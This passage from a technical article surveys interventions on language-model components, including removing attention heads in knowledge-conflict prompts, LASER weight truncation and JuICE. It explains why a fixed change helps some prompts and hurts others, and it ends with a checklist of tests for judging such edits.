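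One theory holds that some attention heads bring in remembered answers and others copy answers from the prompt. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, call them memory heads and context heads. They gave eight models prompts like "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" Removing context heads raised the use of remembered answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing memory heads raised the use of the prompt's answers from 50.3% to 88.8%.

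If each head had a fixed role, switching off the right ones would be a clean way to choose between memory and prompt. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested this with a second kind of conflict, in which a whole coherent passage argues for the false answer. They picked the four heads in a Gemma model whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer in one-sentence conflicts, and then removed the same heads in the longer ones:

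| Head removed | One sentence: prompt's answer | One sentence: remembered answer | Passage: prompt's answer | Passage: remembered answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

In one-sentence conflicts, all four heads had been suppressing the prompt's answer, since removing them made it more likely. In the longer conflicts, two of them had been supporting it. The paper labels them "context heads" in the first case and "memory heads" in the second, which is the reverse of what these effects imply. A developer who removed the head in layer 9 to make the model follow documents would succeed when the document was a single sentence, but would make the model less likely to follow a persuasive passage.

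They also removed whole blocks, one layer at a time, and added a condition with no conflict. Removing the block raised the remembered answer's probability in all three conditions for only one of the model's 26 MLP blocks and six of its 26 attention blocks. Attention does slightly better by this count, but most blocks of both kinds were inconsistent.

Part of that inconsistency is unavoidable. Without a conflict, the model already named the right capital 94% of the time, so removing a block could hardly help. With a persuasive passage, the remembered answer had a probability of only 0.03, so almost any disturbance could raise it. The reversal of the two heads is harder to explain this way, because the prompt's answer still had room to become more likely on the same passages: removing either of the other two heads raised its probability.

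The benefits of separate changes don't always add together, either. Li and colleagues ranked heads whose individual removal made the remembered answer more likely, and then removed several at once in the passage condition. The answer's probability rose from 0.03 to 0.12 with one head removed and to 0.24 with three, but fell to 0.14 with ten. Removing an early head changes the input to later ones, so a head that used to copy from the prompt may start to recall the fact. Removing that head too then makes the remembered answer less likely.

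The JuICE method avoids this by running the model twice. The first run is normal and records the selected heads' outputs. The second adds or subtracts scaled copies of those outputs, so the correction doesn't depend on how it changes the heads' behavior. On six sets of facts with persuasive false passages, Gemma's accuracy rose from 0.2% to 73.4%. A single-run version reached 52.7%.

The same tests showed that removing attention heads outright, which is meant to make a model use its memory, can damage plain recall. When Li and colleagues applied the 2024 paper's head-removal method to Gemma, accuracy without any conflict fell from 78.1% to 61.2%. On questions about who wrote a book, it fell from 73.0% to 33.3%. Average accuracy fell by only about two points in Llama 2 and rose by two in Llama 3, so whether the method does harm depends on the model.

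### When removing MLP weights helps

Some changes to MLP blocks improve answers because stored associations can interfere with the correct one. The word "the" often follows "in", so a model may predict it after "Madrid is located in" instead of naming the country.

Sharma and colleagues introduced a method called LASER in 2023 that can weaken such habits. It splits a weight matrix into rank-one pieces, ordered by strength, and keeps only the strongest. For many datasets, the best setting keeps less than a fifth of the pieces in an MLP matrix in a late layer. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, applied it to Pythia-1B, and the probabilities after "Madrid is located in" changed as follows:

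| Next word | Full model | After truncation |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.499 | 0.027 |
| a | 0.069 | 0.002 |
| Spain | 0.079 | 0.300 |
| southern | 0.023 | 0.044 |

The word "Spain" isn't in the prompt, so the model must still have recalled it after losing most of the pieces of one matrix. The deleted pieces had mainly supported common words that compete with "Spain".

Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on artificial sequences to see how this division arises. After a certain trigger character, the next character was equally likely to be one the model could look up earlier in the sequence or a fixed "noise" character. The full model learned to assign each a probability of about 0.5. When the researchers removed the second MLP block, the probability of the looked-up character rose to about 0.98. The block had learned to predict noise after the trigger, while attention looked up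 the earlier character.

This counts as an improvement only if the looked-up character is always the right answer. On text like the training data, noise really does come next half the time. The full model's average loss there is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. The truncated model gives noise a probability of 0.02 at most, so its loss is at least

−½ ln 0.98 − ½ ln 0.02 ≈ 1.97

So the model gets much better at one task and much worse at predicting ordinary text. The Madrid example has the same problem on a smaller scale, since "Madrid is located in the centre of Spain" is a good sentence. LASER's settings also come from a search on each dataset, so they probably suit that dataset better than others.

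### Why a fixed change can't suit every prompt

The heads that change sides are a case of something more general. Let c(x) be the amount a component adds to the right answer's lead for prompt x. Ignoring normalisation and the reactions of later layers, scaling the component by α changes that lead by

(α − 1) × c(x)

If c(x) is +2 for one prompt and −2 for another, removing the component lowers the first prompt's logit by 2 and raises the second's by 2. Scaling the component by any fixed α other than 1 helps one prompt and hurts the other. This holds for components of any size, whether they belong to an MLP block or to attention.

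Training makes such trade-offs likely. If a model has reached the lowest loss it can on its training text, a tiny change in any component's scale leaves the average loss the same. A change that helps one kind of prompt must then hurt others by the same total amount. Suppose the change lowers the loss by 0.1 on prompts that make up 1% of the text. The average loss on the other 99% then rises by about 0.001, too little for a general benchmark to detect. But if the whole increase falls on another 1% of the text, the loss there rises by 0.1.

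Real models aren't exactly at this minimum, and developers usually train them further on different text. Some changes can therefore help almost everywhere, as Yao and colleagues' learned factors seem to. Larger changes also raise the average loss, at a rate that depends on the component. A single number, such as a super weight, can be more sensitive than a whole block.

One option is to let the change depend on the prompt. Stoehr and colleagues compute their multipliers from each activation, and these kept nearly all their effect on new prompts with the same template. But this approach requires choosing the right change for each prompt. Xu and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard statistical classifier, to choose among masks for each prompt and found no significant benefit.

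### What to check before trusting an intervention

Each of the failures so far would have escaped at least one of the usual tests. Anyone who changes a component, however small, should therefore run several:

| Test | Damage it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Unrelated facts, in answers the model writes itself | Lost recall that a comparison of two answers can miss |
| Other facts about the same subject, and the same relation for other subjects | Effects that spread through shared neurons or similar edit keys |
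| Arithmetic in several steps | Harm to abilities that share the same weights, which tests of facts don't measure |
| Answers from documents, both true and false, short and long | Heads or blocks whose role changes with the kind of prompt |
| Loss on ordinary text | Missing word associations and general disruption |
| The same change to a control component | Effects that any disturbance of that size would cause |

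The control should match the target in type and be similar in depth and output size. Sun and colleagues didn't match their controls by output size. Random weights in the same matrices are a good control for changes to single weights, as the OLMo training experiment showed.

It helps to count how many answers the change fixes and how many it breaks in each test, since the average can stay the same even when there are many of both. Running the unmodified model twice shows how many answers change by chance. The prompts used to choose a component and its scaling factor should differ from those used to test them, and include more than one wording and more than one kind of conflict.
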